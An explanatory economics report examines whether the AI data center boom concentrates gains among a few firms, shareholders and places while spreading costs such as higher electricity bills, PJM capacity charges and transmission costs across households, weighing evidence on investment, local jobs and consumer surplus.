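# Concentrated AI gains, widely spread costs, and the political backlash against AI

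## The argument that AI enriches a few and charges everyone

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, buildings full of computers that also run other online services and use large amounts of electricity. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a small group of American technology companies has spent record sums on them. Over the same period, many Americans have turned against the construction, and increasingly against the technology. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll from September 2026 in which only 28 percent of Americans wanted AI to move ahead at full speed.

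One explanation of this hostility is that AI enriches a small number of firms, shareholders and places, while some of its costs, above all for electricity, fall on millions of people who did not choose it. Economists and political scientists have studied a similar pattern in oil and gas booms. They call it "Dutch disease" when a booming industry pushes up wages, prices or the currency and other industries shrink. They call it a "resource curse" when resource-rich countries end up with worse growth or government, though the causes and extent of this are still disputed. The argument that AI repeats this pattern and so provokes a backlash combines several claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

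### The building boom

*Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) traces small data centers back to the late 1990s, before the AI boom. Worldwide capacity tripled between 2015 and 2024. The newer sites are larger and pack together specialized chips, partly to train new AI models and partly for "inference", the computing that a finished model needs each time someone uses it. Collyns cites a Deloitte estimate that inference makes up about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023. This shift matters politically because it limits where companies can build. They can train models wherever power is cheap, but inference has to happen fairly near users to keep delays short, so the industry cannot put all its data centers in sparsely populated areas.

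The main builders are the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centers. Collyns counts five: Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Few other companies could afford to build at this scale. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus, with a capacity roughly equal to the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $41 billion. About two-thirds of the cost of a typical training campus goes to computing equipment and one-third to real estate and power infrastructure. The five companies' combined capital spending on buildings and equipment rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their operations bring in.

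Published figures for a year of AI investment range from about $600 billion to more than $800 billion, mostly because they count different things. The Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle, in a note covered by Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*, put AI investment in the United States in 2026 at about $600 billion, or some 2 percent of GDP and a tenth of all business fixed investment. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment that fill them is running at an annual rate of roughly $840 billion, or 2½ percent of GDP. That total includes the kind of spending businesses did before the boom. The amount above the 2015 to 2022 trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

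Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 spending plans of Amazon ($220 billion), Google ($195–205 billion), Microsoft ($170 billion) and Meta ($135–145 billion) and gets $720–740 billion. Spending was just over a third as high two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. These totals are company-wide, including foreign sites and buildings unrelated to AI. For investment inside the United States, $600 billion and 2 percent of GDP remain reasonable round numbers. If Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for 2025 to 2032 is right, investment will average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took.

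Electricity use is harder to measure, because operators seldom disclose what a site consumes. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, therefore estimate it from shipments of computer equipment, modeling how much power each device and its cooling will draw. Their *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers could use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, describes that as a possible doubling, which implies a share today of very roughly 6 to 8 percent. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 20 percent by 2035, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*. Such forecasts are unsettled, and BloombergNEF's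 forecast of the capacity data centers will need by 2035 is 83 percent higher than the one it made the previous December.

A Harvard-led study from November 2026 gives a smaller national number because it covers only the largest sites. It finds that 403 of them use about 82 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), as much as nearly 8 million homes and about 2 percent of the US total. But the load is very uneven, and in at least four states hyperscale sites alone use 10 percent or more of the electricity sold, as Aldern (2026) reports from the study in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. In Oregon, an extreme case, data centers' share rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent in a decade, and they account for 96 percent of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity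 use* (2026).

### Who gains a lot and who pays a little

A *concentrated gain* is a benefit that goes to a few people, firms or places, so that each receives a lot. For example, Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* mentions that 600 employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cashed in stock worth $6.6 billion. They received $11 million each on average.

A *diffuse cost* is spread over so many people that each pays little, even if the total is large. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) found that AI companies' demand for components has pushed up prices, and that the increase now reaches consumer electronics. A family that buys a laptop may therefore pay a little more because of a boom it has no part in. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also found higher prices for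 data center inputs such as memory chips.

Economists use *rent* to mean income above what is needed to keep a resource or firm in its present use. If the owner of an oil well would keep pumping at $30 a barrel and the market price is $70, the other $40 is rent.

Finally, a *ratepayer* is anyone who pays a utility's regulated electricity prices, such as a family or a local bakery. Large data centers that buy from a utility are ratepayers too, and much of the dispute over electricity is about how to divide a utility's costs among its customers.

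Simple arithmetic shows how a small charge can turn into a large sum. Suppose that data centers add $5 a month to the electricity bills of 25 million households:

$5 × 12 months = $60 per household per year

$60 × 25 million households = $1.5 billion per year

Suppose also that five companies would otherwise have had to pay this money. Each then saves $300 million a year, which is five million times what any one household loses. A family that spends several evenings at hearings about $60 probably gives up more than it could gain, while a company with $300 million at stake can keep lawyers and lobbyists on the case for years. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the companies save every dollar the households pay. In a real electricity market, some of the money may go to the owners of power plants instead. The $1.5 billion total is about 0.2 percent of what Amazon, Google,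 Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend in 2026, so a sum that matters to millions of households could be a minor part of the cost of the boom.

### The five claims

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. **The gains are concentrated.** Most of the income and wealth from the AI boom goes to a few firms, to their shareholders and best-paid employees, and to a few places.
2. **The costs are diffuse.** Households and businesses across whole regions pay for part of the boom, chiefly through electricity bills but also through dearer electronics and higher interest rates. Each pays little and the total is large.
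3. **The pattern resembles a resource boom.** Like oil, AI yields large rents to a few owners while employing few people, and it draws money, workers and power away from other industries.
4. **This pattern drives the backlash.** A backlash is organized political opposition that tries to reverse or stop a development already under way. People join it because they are paying for other people's gains, and other grievances matter less.
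5. **The backlash yields regulation that misses the costs.** Politicians answer with measures such as a moratorium, a temporary legal ban on approving or building new projects, and the costs that people complained about stay where they were.

Who gains from AI and who pays for it are questions of measurement, and they are difficult because share prices are public but the reasons for a higher power bill are not. Whether AI resembles oil depends on which feature of an oil boom causes the harm. If the harm comes from scarce workers and capital moving into one industry, AI can resemble oil without any change in how governments behave. If it comes from governments living on resource income and so needing their citizens less, the comparison holds only if public budgets depend on income from AI.

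The claim about what drives the backlash is hard to test because the possible causes occur together. Axios reports that Morgan Stanley strategists told clients that investors' two main worries about public opposition were job loss and electric bills. A voter may hold both grievances and also dislike how data centers look. AI's gains may well be concentrated and its costs widely spread, while people oppose data centers for some other reason. In that case, dividing electricity costs more fairly would help ratepayers but do little to reduce the opposition.

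The claim about regulation should be tested by *targeting*, which is how closely a rule acts on the cost it is meant to remove and on the party that causes it. A county's ban on new construction might spare its residents the noise and traffic but have no effect on a power price that the whole region shares. If the residents' complaint was noise and traffic, the ban might still be just what they wanted. So how we should judge a rule depends partly on which costs people object to, and therefore on what drives the backlash.

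### Versions of the argument, and its mirror image

Krugman's essay is one of the best-known versions of this argument. He calls AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" and argues that corporations have never spent so much money to create so few jobs, while helping to push up interest rates for everyone else. He points out that most of a data center's cost is computing hardware, most of which is imported. But he presents the uneven distribution of gains and costs as one of several reasons for AI's unpopularity, rather than as the driver of the backlash. Another reason he gives is the industry's own warnings that its products may destroy jobs or even the human race.

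In the same article on investors, Axios calls the boom a windfall for "a select few" and concludes that anger is bound to follow, because so few people are benefiting and jobs are already being lost. Another Axios piece, *Behind the Curtain*, describes further political and economic effects: voters revolt over electricity bills, water use, giant buildings and lost jobs; Democrats compete to restrict data centers; Republicans back away from the industry in the campaign for the November 2026 elections; and construction slows.

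The comparison with resource booms has come mainly from people who watch financial markets. In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, called the AI boom a form of Dutch disease, according to Stocktwits' *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy*. Slok argues that the boom absorbs capital, electricity and workers, and that high interest rates hold back housing and car sales but hardly affect the AI companies, which keep spending. A month later, the public radio program *Here and Now* discussed the same question in WWNO's *Is the U.S. economy suffering from 'Dutch disease'?* (2026).

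Other writers describe the reverse. "The costs are concentrated while the benefits are diffuse," according to the AI newsletter Gradient Flow. On this view, people who live beside a data center put up with the construction, the humming and the altered landscape, while the benefits go to users and companies far away. The newsletter adds that local bans may move computing to another state or country without reducing it, a doubt about regulation that resembles the fifth claim. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), draws a parallel with the opening of trade in the 1990s, when gains spread thinly across a nation hid heavy losses in particular towns.

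In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) disputes Krugman's account of the gains. Smith argues that ordinary Americans already benefit through construction jobs, public finances, the wider economy, and their own use of AI. He grants that nobody yet knows how AI will affect the distribution of income in the long run, and that ordinary Americans could be getting more out of the boom.

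The two descriptions partly concern different costs and gains. Noise from a data center affects its neighbors, while the cost of a new power line can fall on every customer of the utility. A rise in Microsoft's share price benefits its shareholders, a useful chatbot may help anyone with a phone, and property tax revenue stays near the site. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of about 28,000 people, Gradient Flow puts Microsoft's expected property tax for 2026 at $19.6 million, or $700 per resident.

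Whether the costs are local or diffuse affects who is likely to oppose AI and what the remedies are. If the costs are local, opposition should be strongest near the sites, and the obvious remedies are compensation and a real say in what gets built. If the costs are diffuse, opposition should also appear among ratepayers who have never seen a data center, and the remedy is to change how utilities set their prices. Gradient Flow emphasizes local costs, but it puts opposition at close to 70 percent and finds it among people with no project nearby. Electricity bills could explain that, but so could fear of losing a job.

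## Concentrated gains: which firms, people and places benefit

People can gain from the AI boom by owning shares in the companies behind it, working for them, living where they build, or using AI. The gains from owning shares are by far the most concentrated, and those from using AI are the most widespread.

### Shares and profits

Furman calculates that seven companies accounted for about two-fifths of the rise in the US stock market's total value since ChatGPT appeared. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Much of this value depends on future profits that investors expect, so part of it could disappear.

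The value of American households' shares, in AI companies and all others, grew by nearly $11 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 to a record $74 trillion, according to *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). The wealthiest 1 percent held 51 percent of stocks and mutual fund shares, and the bottom half held less than 1 percent. If everyone owned the same mix of shares, market gains would be divided in the same proportions. The top 10 percent own 88 percent of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026).

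Stock ownership is uneven even among the rich. The top 0.1 percent held $13.3 trillion of stocks and mutual funds in early 2026, $2 trillion more than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026) reports that the total wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent.

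These figures somewhat overstate the concentration because they leave out retirement accounts. Only 19 percent of families owned individual stocks directly in 2025 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026), but many more own stocks through a retirement plan. AI also did not create this pattern. The bottom half's share was about 1 percent throughout the preceding year (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026), and a boom in any other listed industry would have enriched mostly the same people. The AI boom stands out for its size and for how few companies produced it.

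### What the boom adds to GDP

Rising share prices make owners richer, but they do not necessarily mean that the country produces more. Furman used FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting, to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015 to 2022 trend. He estimated that by the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Shareholders also spend some of their gains from the stock market boom. Together, the boom and the extra data center spending have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

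The extra spending itself came to 1.3 percent of GDP, about four times its effect. The difference is almost entirely due to imports. GDP measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When a company imports a $30,000 chip, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and GDP stays the same. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports (about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction). That leaves

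1.3 percent of GDP × 25 percent ≈ 0.3 percent of GDP

for American production. The full model also allows for knock-on effects, such as higher interest rates, but the result is about the same. Much of the remaining money goes to chip makers in Asia.

With GDP at roughly $34 trillion, 0.3 percent is about $100 billion a year, or about an eighth of the $840 billion that businesses now spend each year on data centers and equipment.

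A much larger figure circulated a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) covered Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That figure did not measure how much the economy would have grown without the boom. Furman warned at the time that without it, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more.

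The 2026 estimate comes from a single model and leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, which could eventually benefit far more people than the construction does. Furman calls the signs of such a gain so far "debatable and not large", and Carollo and colleagues also judge the effect on productivity to be small.

### Pay and jobs

Smith argues that construction workers are among the boom's winners. Construction employment has risen since late 2022, in numbers and as a share of the workforce, and most strongly in the trades that data centers need. Construction workers' pay has also risen faster than prices since mid-2022. Krugman doubts that the boom creates many construction jobs, noting that total spending on business construction has been flat. Both can be right, because other kinds of construction have shrunk. Furman finds that nonresidential construction other than data centers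 and power fell by 13 percent in a year, after adjusting for costs. Some of the electricians and builders now working on data centers might otherwise have been building factories or offices.

Data centers create few permanent jobs. A large campus typically costs $500 million to $2 billion and employs 50 to 200 people to run it, according to Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026). That is roughly one permanent job for every $10 million invested.

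Thirty metropolitan areas account for two-thirds of US postings for jobs that involve developing or applying AI, according to Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*. These jobs are less concentrated than share ownership, since the 30 largest metropolitan areas are home to a little under half of all Americans. But the concentration may last. The same article cites research by Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, who estimate that a new technology like AI can take around 50 years to spread fully across the country, and that the places where it began keep many of the most skilled jobs for decades.

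### What host counties gain

A data center's effect on the surrounding county is hard to measure because companies choose places with power, fiber-optic cables and often a growing economy, which would probably have done well anyway. Many forecasts of job gains do not address this problem. They use models that assume spending creates a fixed number of jobs per dollar at the site, its suppliers and local shops. According to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), the resulting totals can be much larger than the number of people the data center employs.

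Three research teams have tried to separate the effect of data centers from the advantages of their locations. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, follow US counties from 1995 to 2020. They use two "shift-share instruments", which predict how much data center business a county should attract without using its own recent economic record. Each instrument multiplies an older local characteristic, the "share", by growth in other countries, the "shift":

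- how close the county is to a junction of the long-distance fiber network, multiplied by the growth of data center revenue in China
- the county's share of the nation's urban college population in 1980, multiplied by the growth of data center revenue outside the United States and China

Suppose two counties are alike except that one lies beside a fiber junction. When demand for data centers rises worldwide, the county beside the junction should attract more of them. If its economy then grows faster than the other's, researchers using this method attribute the extra growth to data centers.

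Alvarez and colleagues estimate the effects of a roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center revenue (one unit on a natural log scale). By 2020, such an increase had raised employment by 3.9 percent, business establishments by about 6 percent and income on tax returns by 8.2 percent. It had also raised house prices by about 18 percent of their 1995 level. It raised construction jobs by 60 percent as of 2005, but by only 7 percent as of 2020. Total wages and the number of tax returns both rose by 5.9 percent, which suggests the county gained earners rather than higher pay per earner.

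The employment result is fragile, falling to 2.6 percent and losing statistical significance when the researchers compare counties only with others in the same state. The effects on house prices, establishments and income remain. The instrument based on college education is also questionable, because counties with many students or graduates in 1980 may have prospered in the internet era for other reasons. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replace it with measures of where terrain made long-distance routes cheap to build and where a data center could connect to the fiber network. They still find gains in jobs and income and a lasting rise in house prices.

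Bahar and Wright have changed their results more substantially. In the May 2026 version, they studied 93 counties that received their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. They used a method called synthetic control, comparing each county with a weighted mix of counties that had none but whose employment had followed the same path beforehand. Private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, and wages rose by about 3 percent. House prices did not change significantly.

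Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* presents Bahar and Wright's revised results, which cover about 1,500 facilities and compare places where companies built data centers with places where they announced one and then canceled it. Employment rises over the first decade by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, but this amounts to only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Home prices rise by 2 to 5 percent. The wage gain has disappeared, and the summary no longer includes an increase in total employment. The smaller number of jobs is easier to believe because the earlier estimate of 4,400 jobs was at least 22 times the permanent staff of one large campus, although about half the counties later attracted more facilities.

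Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compare counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose about 0.9 percent in the first three years and 3.5 percent in the longer term. In metropolitan counties, employment rose 4.1 percent and wages rose 5.5 percent, while less populous counties saw almost no effect on either. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* attributes the gap to the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that cities already have. Rural counties have to bring many of them in from outside, and much of the money leaves with them, though rural unemployment does fall slightly.

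| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Pay | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues, May 2026 | Counties with more or less predicted data center growth | +3.9%, not significant within states | Total wages +5.9%, tax returns also +5.9% | House prices up by 18% of their 1995 level |
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | Host counties and weighted mixes of other counties | +4–5% | +3% | No significant change in prices |
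| Brookings, revised results | Built and canceled projects | About 100–200 jobs | No change | Home prices +2–5% |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties with a first data center and similar counties without | +3.5%, almost none in rural counties | +5% | Building permits +16% |

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Bahar and Wright found that host counties were already growing faster than others before the data centers arrived. If Yue and Zeng's comparison counties do not fully match that growth, they overestimate the data centers' effect. Places where projects were canceled are a closer match, since companies had considered them suitable too. But there are only 52 canceled projects, and whatever stopped a project, such as a lack of power, might also have slowed the local economy.

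The studies also measure different things. Alvarez and colleagues track the growth of all data center business in a county, while the other two teams start from the first facility. The 100 to 200 jobs are in industries closely tied to data centers, whereas the percentages for total employment include every local shop and contractor. Much of the data predates the giant AI campuses now under construction, whose effects could differ.

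Together, the studies suggest that counties that host data centers gain something, that cities gain more than rural areas, and that the number of jobs is small compared with the investment. Higher house prices help homeowners but hurt renters and people who want to buy, and some of the county studies also find higher electricity prices. Not all of the evidence on house prices is causal. Homes near data centers in Northern Virginia tend to sell for more, according to a George Mason University analysis covered in Straight Arrow News' *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, but roads, airports and employers may have attracted both the buyers and the data centers.

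Tax revenue can be the largest local gain, as it is in Mount Pleasant, but local and state governments do not share it equally. Property tax goes to governments near the site, while 36 states charge no sales tax on building and equipping data centers. According to a Harvard Kennedy School event announcement (2026), these exemptions cost Georgia $2.5 billion this year (more than $200 per resident), Virginia $1.9 billion and Texas $1 billion.

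These are true losses only if the companies would have come without the exemption. Many of the largest operators probably would have. State incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in the counties that host them, and Bahar and Wright find that power, land and fiber determine where these operators build. Tax breaks may matter more in counties whose data centers rent space to other companies, where incentives equal 62 percent of investment.

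### What users gain

The main objection to the claim that AI's gains are concentrated is that it leaves out the people who use AI. More than a billion people do, and many pay little or nothing. On this view, shareholders' profits are only the visible part of a much wider benefit, much as a search engine is worth far more to its users than it earns for its owner.

City Journal argues that AI puts expensive, specialized skills within reach of ordinary people and small firms. It cites a field study in which customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. The least experienced and least skilled workers improved by 34 percent, while the best hardly improved. In a randomized study of professional writing, AI cut the time needed by 40 percent, and the weakest writers gained most.

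Such experiments measure what people can do with AI, but not who keeps the proceeds. If a support worker resolves a third more issues, the worker may get a raise, the employer may hire fewer people, or customers may pay less. The gains also depend on how much people use AI, which is uneven. According to Brookings, people in Washington, D.C. used Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.82 times as much as expected from the city's population, while use in Mississippi was far below the expected level. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

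Smith points out that economists have underrated a technology before. In 1998, Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. Smith cites later research that found households gained substantially from online shopping and fast internet access.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. GDP does not include this surplus, so a free chatbot answer can be useful without raising GDP. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated from the answers that its consumer surplus in the United States was $97 billion in 2024. Such answers are imprecise, and use has grown since then. Still, the estimated surplus is about as large as Furman's estimate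 of what data center construction now adds to GDP each year, and tens of millions of people share it.

The usual reply is that people rarely notice such benefits or credit the industry for them. An hour saved on a difficult letter doesn't show up on a bank statement, but a higher electricity bill does. Chatbots also work just as well for people whose county has rejected a data center, so even grateful users have little reason to want one nearby. City Journal itself concedes that supporters of AI have yet to answer the "story of concentration".

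This reply is about politics, and the benefits are still real. Consumer surplus is neither income nor wealth, so most of the income and wealth from AI can still go to a few people while many others benefit from using it. But consumer surplus counts against Krugman's stronger claim that "hardly any of the benefits" reach regular Americans.

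## Diffuse costs: how a data center can change a household's electricity bill

Households bear any costs of the AI boom indirectly, through the prices of other things, above all electricity. An electricity bill covers the running costs of power plants, payments that keep enough plants available for the hottest and coldest days, high-voltage transmission lines, and local wires. A new data center can raise each of these costs, but it also buys a lot of electricity and so helps pay for the existing grid, which puts downward pressure on everyone else's bills. The net effect can be to increase or decrease a household's bill.

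### Wholesale energy prices

In much of the United States, power plants sell their electricity in a wholesale market. The grid operator calls on the cheapest plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. Every plant it uses is paid the price of the most expensive one. Suppose plants costing up to $40 per megawatt-hour can meet demand, but a new data center forces the operator to start one that costs $50. (A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, a little more than an average home uses in a month.) Every buyer then pays $50, even for electricity from plants whose own costs have not changed.

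*Processing Power*, a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor, uses a model of the country's power plants to estimate how much data centers raise wholesale electricity prices. For each hour, they calculate the cheapest way to meet demand with and without data centers, then compare the resulting prices. They find that by 2025 data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. In their preferred scenario, the national increase reaches 12.3 percent by 2028.

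The increase depends heavily on the hour, because some plants cost far more to run than others. In 2025, the average running cost was about $31 per megawatt-hour for coal units, $47 for gas and $356 for oil, and individual gas units ranged from $14 to $558. On a mild night, a data center may need only a gas plant slightly more expensive than the last one turned on, while on a hot afternoon it may need one that costs several times as much.

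These estimates also rest on assumptions about how much electricity data centers use. About a third of the sites in the data do not report their power capacity, and Kay and colleagues could not observe actual use at any site. An earlier abstract of *Processing Power* (2026), from March, put the national increase at only 3 to 5 percent. The first model held power flows between regions fixed, while the revised one lets 23 regional markets trade up to the capacity of the lines between them. In the revised results, trade spreads the price increases to regions with few data centers, so people can pay more for electricity because of data centers in other regions.

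Kay and colleagues also find that about half of the extra money generators receive is a transfer to plants that would have run anyway. This economic rent goes to the plants' owners rather than to the technology companies.

Some price increases are local because, when the power lines into an area are full, the grid operator has to run expensive plants nearby. The resulting gap between the area's price and the price elsewhere is called a congestion charge. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found that this charge rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after a location's first data center opened, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics. Across all openings, the average increase was $1.45. A home that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $15 to $23 more per year if the utility passed on the full amount.

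Wholesale energy is only part of a household's bill, so an increase in the wholesale price raises the bill by a smaller percentage. If wholesale energy makes up 40 percent of the bill, a 6.9 percent increase in its price raises the bill by about 2.8 percent.

### PJM and its capacity auctions

A grid needs enough power plants for the few hours of the year when demand peaks. Some plants run so rarely that selling energy alone would not cover their costs. A *capacity market* is an auction that pays power plants to be available in future years, and electricity customers bear the cost.

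PJM Interconnection runs the capacity auctions at the center of the dispute over data centers. It operates the grid for all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC, a territory of 67 million people that includes northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers. PJM directs the flow of power over more than 88,000 miles of transmission lines, runs the wholesale market and plans new lines (PJM, 2026). Local utilities deliver the electricity and bill customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve PJM's market rules.

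Before each auction, PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve. Plant owners then offer capacity, and PJM pays the owners it selects a price per megawatt per day for a year that starts in June. PJM normally holds the auction three years before that year begins, but it held recent auctions later, which left investors less time to build new plants in response.

The auction price rose more than ninefold, from $28.92 for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It then hit a temporary price cap three times in a row. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has estimated how much of the cost is due to data centers by recalculating the auctions without them. The table combines the prices with the monitor's estimates, as reported by RTO Insider for 2025/26 and in separate Utility Dive briefs for 2027/28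 and 2028/29. The amounts for 2026/27 are the monitor's four-year totals minus the other three years.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
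| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

To see what such prices mean for a family, suppose that its home accounts for 2 kilowatts (0.002 megawatts) of the capacity its utility has to buy:

$28.92 × 0.002 × 365 days ≈ $21 per year

$325 × 0.002 × 365 days ≈ $237 per year

The difference is $18 a month. Many customers pay less because their utility's own power plants or long-term contracts protect it from the auction price. Utility Dive reported that bills at some PJM utilities would rise by 10 to 20 percent when the 2025/26 prices took effect on June 1, 2025. PJM's capacity costs rose by 398 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*.

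The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions to data centers. The $6.3 billion for 2028/29 amounts to $94 for each of PJM's 67 million residents, although businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay part of it. The cap lowers the actual price more than it lowers the price the monitor calculates for an auction without data centers. This narrows the gap between the two, so the percentages can fall even if data centers matter just as much. Without the cap, the 2027/28 price would have been $529.80, according to Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). Forecast peak demand for that year had risen by 5,250 megawatts, including 5,100 from data centers.

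About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 relates to data centers that companies had not yet built but might open by then, according to the monitor's report, which Utility Dive covered. If those data centers never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

High prices are supposed to attract new power plants but have so far attracted few. In its July 2026 auction for 2028/29, PJM bought almost all the capacity offered, 138,318 of 139,595 megawatts. Only 525 megawatts of what it bought came from new plants and upgrades to old ones. PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage in ten years. New Jersey blames investors' uncertainty about how fast data centers will grow and about PJM's own plans to reform the market. While supply responds this slowly, most of the higher price goes to the owners of existing plants.

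Some critics blame PJM more than the data centers. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Consumer advocates from four states and Washington, DC, made a related complaint about the 2025/26 auction, arguing that PJM had tools to manage demand and speed up new supply but treated both as beyond its control.

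These explanations are compatible with the monitor's. When supply is tight, a small change in supply or demand moves the price a lot, so PJM could have lowered the price by correcting its model or by leaving out data centers. Each estimate compares the actual price with a different alternative, so neither disproves the other, and adding them together would count some of the same dollars twice.

PJM's next capacity auction, for 2029/30, opens on December 9, 2026, with a price cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91 (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). Consumer advocates from Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois have asked FERC to postpone it because PJM's forecast includes data centers that companies may never build. The market monitor also wants a delay (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

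### Transmission lines and who pays for them

A large data center may need a new line to connect it to the grid, and sometimes stronger lines and substations far away. Utilities recover this spending over many years through charges that regulators approve. Other customers owe nothing for the connection if the data center pays for it, but they all share the cost if the utility adds it to its general transmission charges. Utility Dive reports an estimate by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that PJM's ratepayers will pay about $4.4 billion for data center transmission projects approved in 2024.

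How these costs are divided matters as much as their size. A common method charges each customer according to its demand when the whole system is at its peak. If a new line costs $100 million a year and a data center accounts for 10 percent of peak demand, the data center pays $10 million. If it runs its own generators during the few peak hours used to set its share, that share can fall to zero. The other customers then pay the full $100 million, even if the utility built the line for the data center.

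In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) model these effects for Texas, which has its own grid and divides transmission costs according to demand at summer peaks. They assume that developers complete all 371 projects announced in the state, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. They calculate which plants and lines the grid would need, how wholesale prices would change, and what households would pay from May to October.

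In the main case, with 2023 weather, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. A home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a summer month would pay $16.40 more. Wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for 32 percent. If data centers pay none of the transmission costs, the increase is 1.87 cents. With weather from other years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

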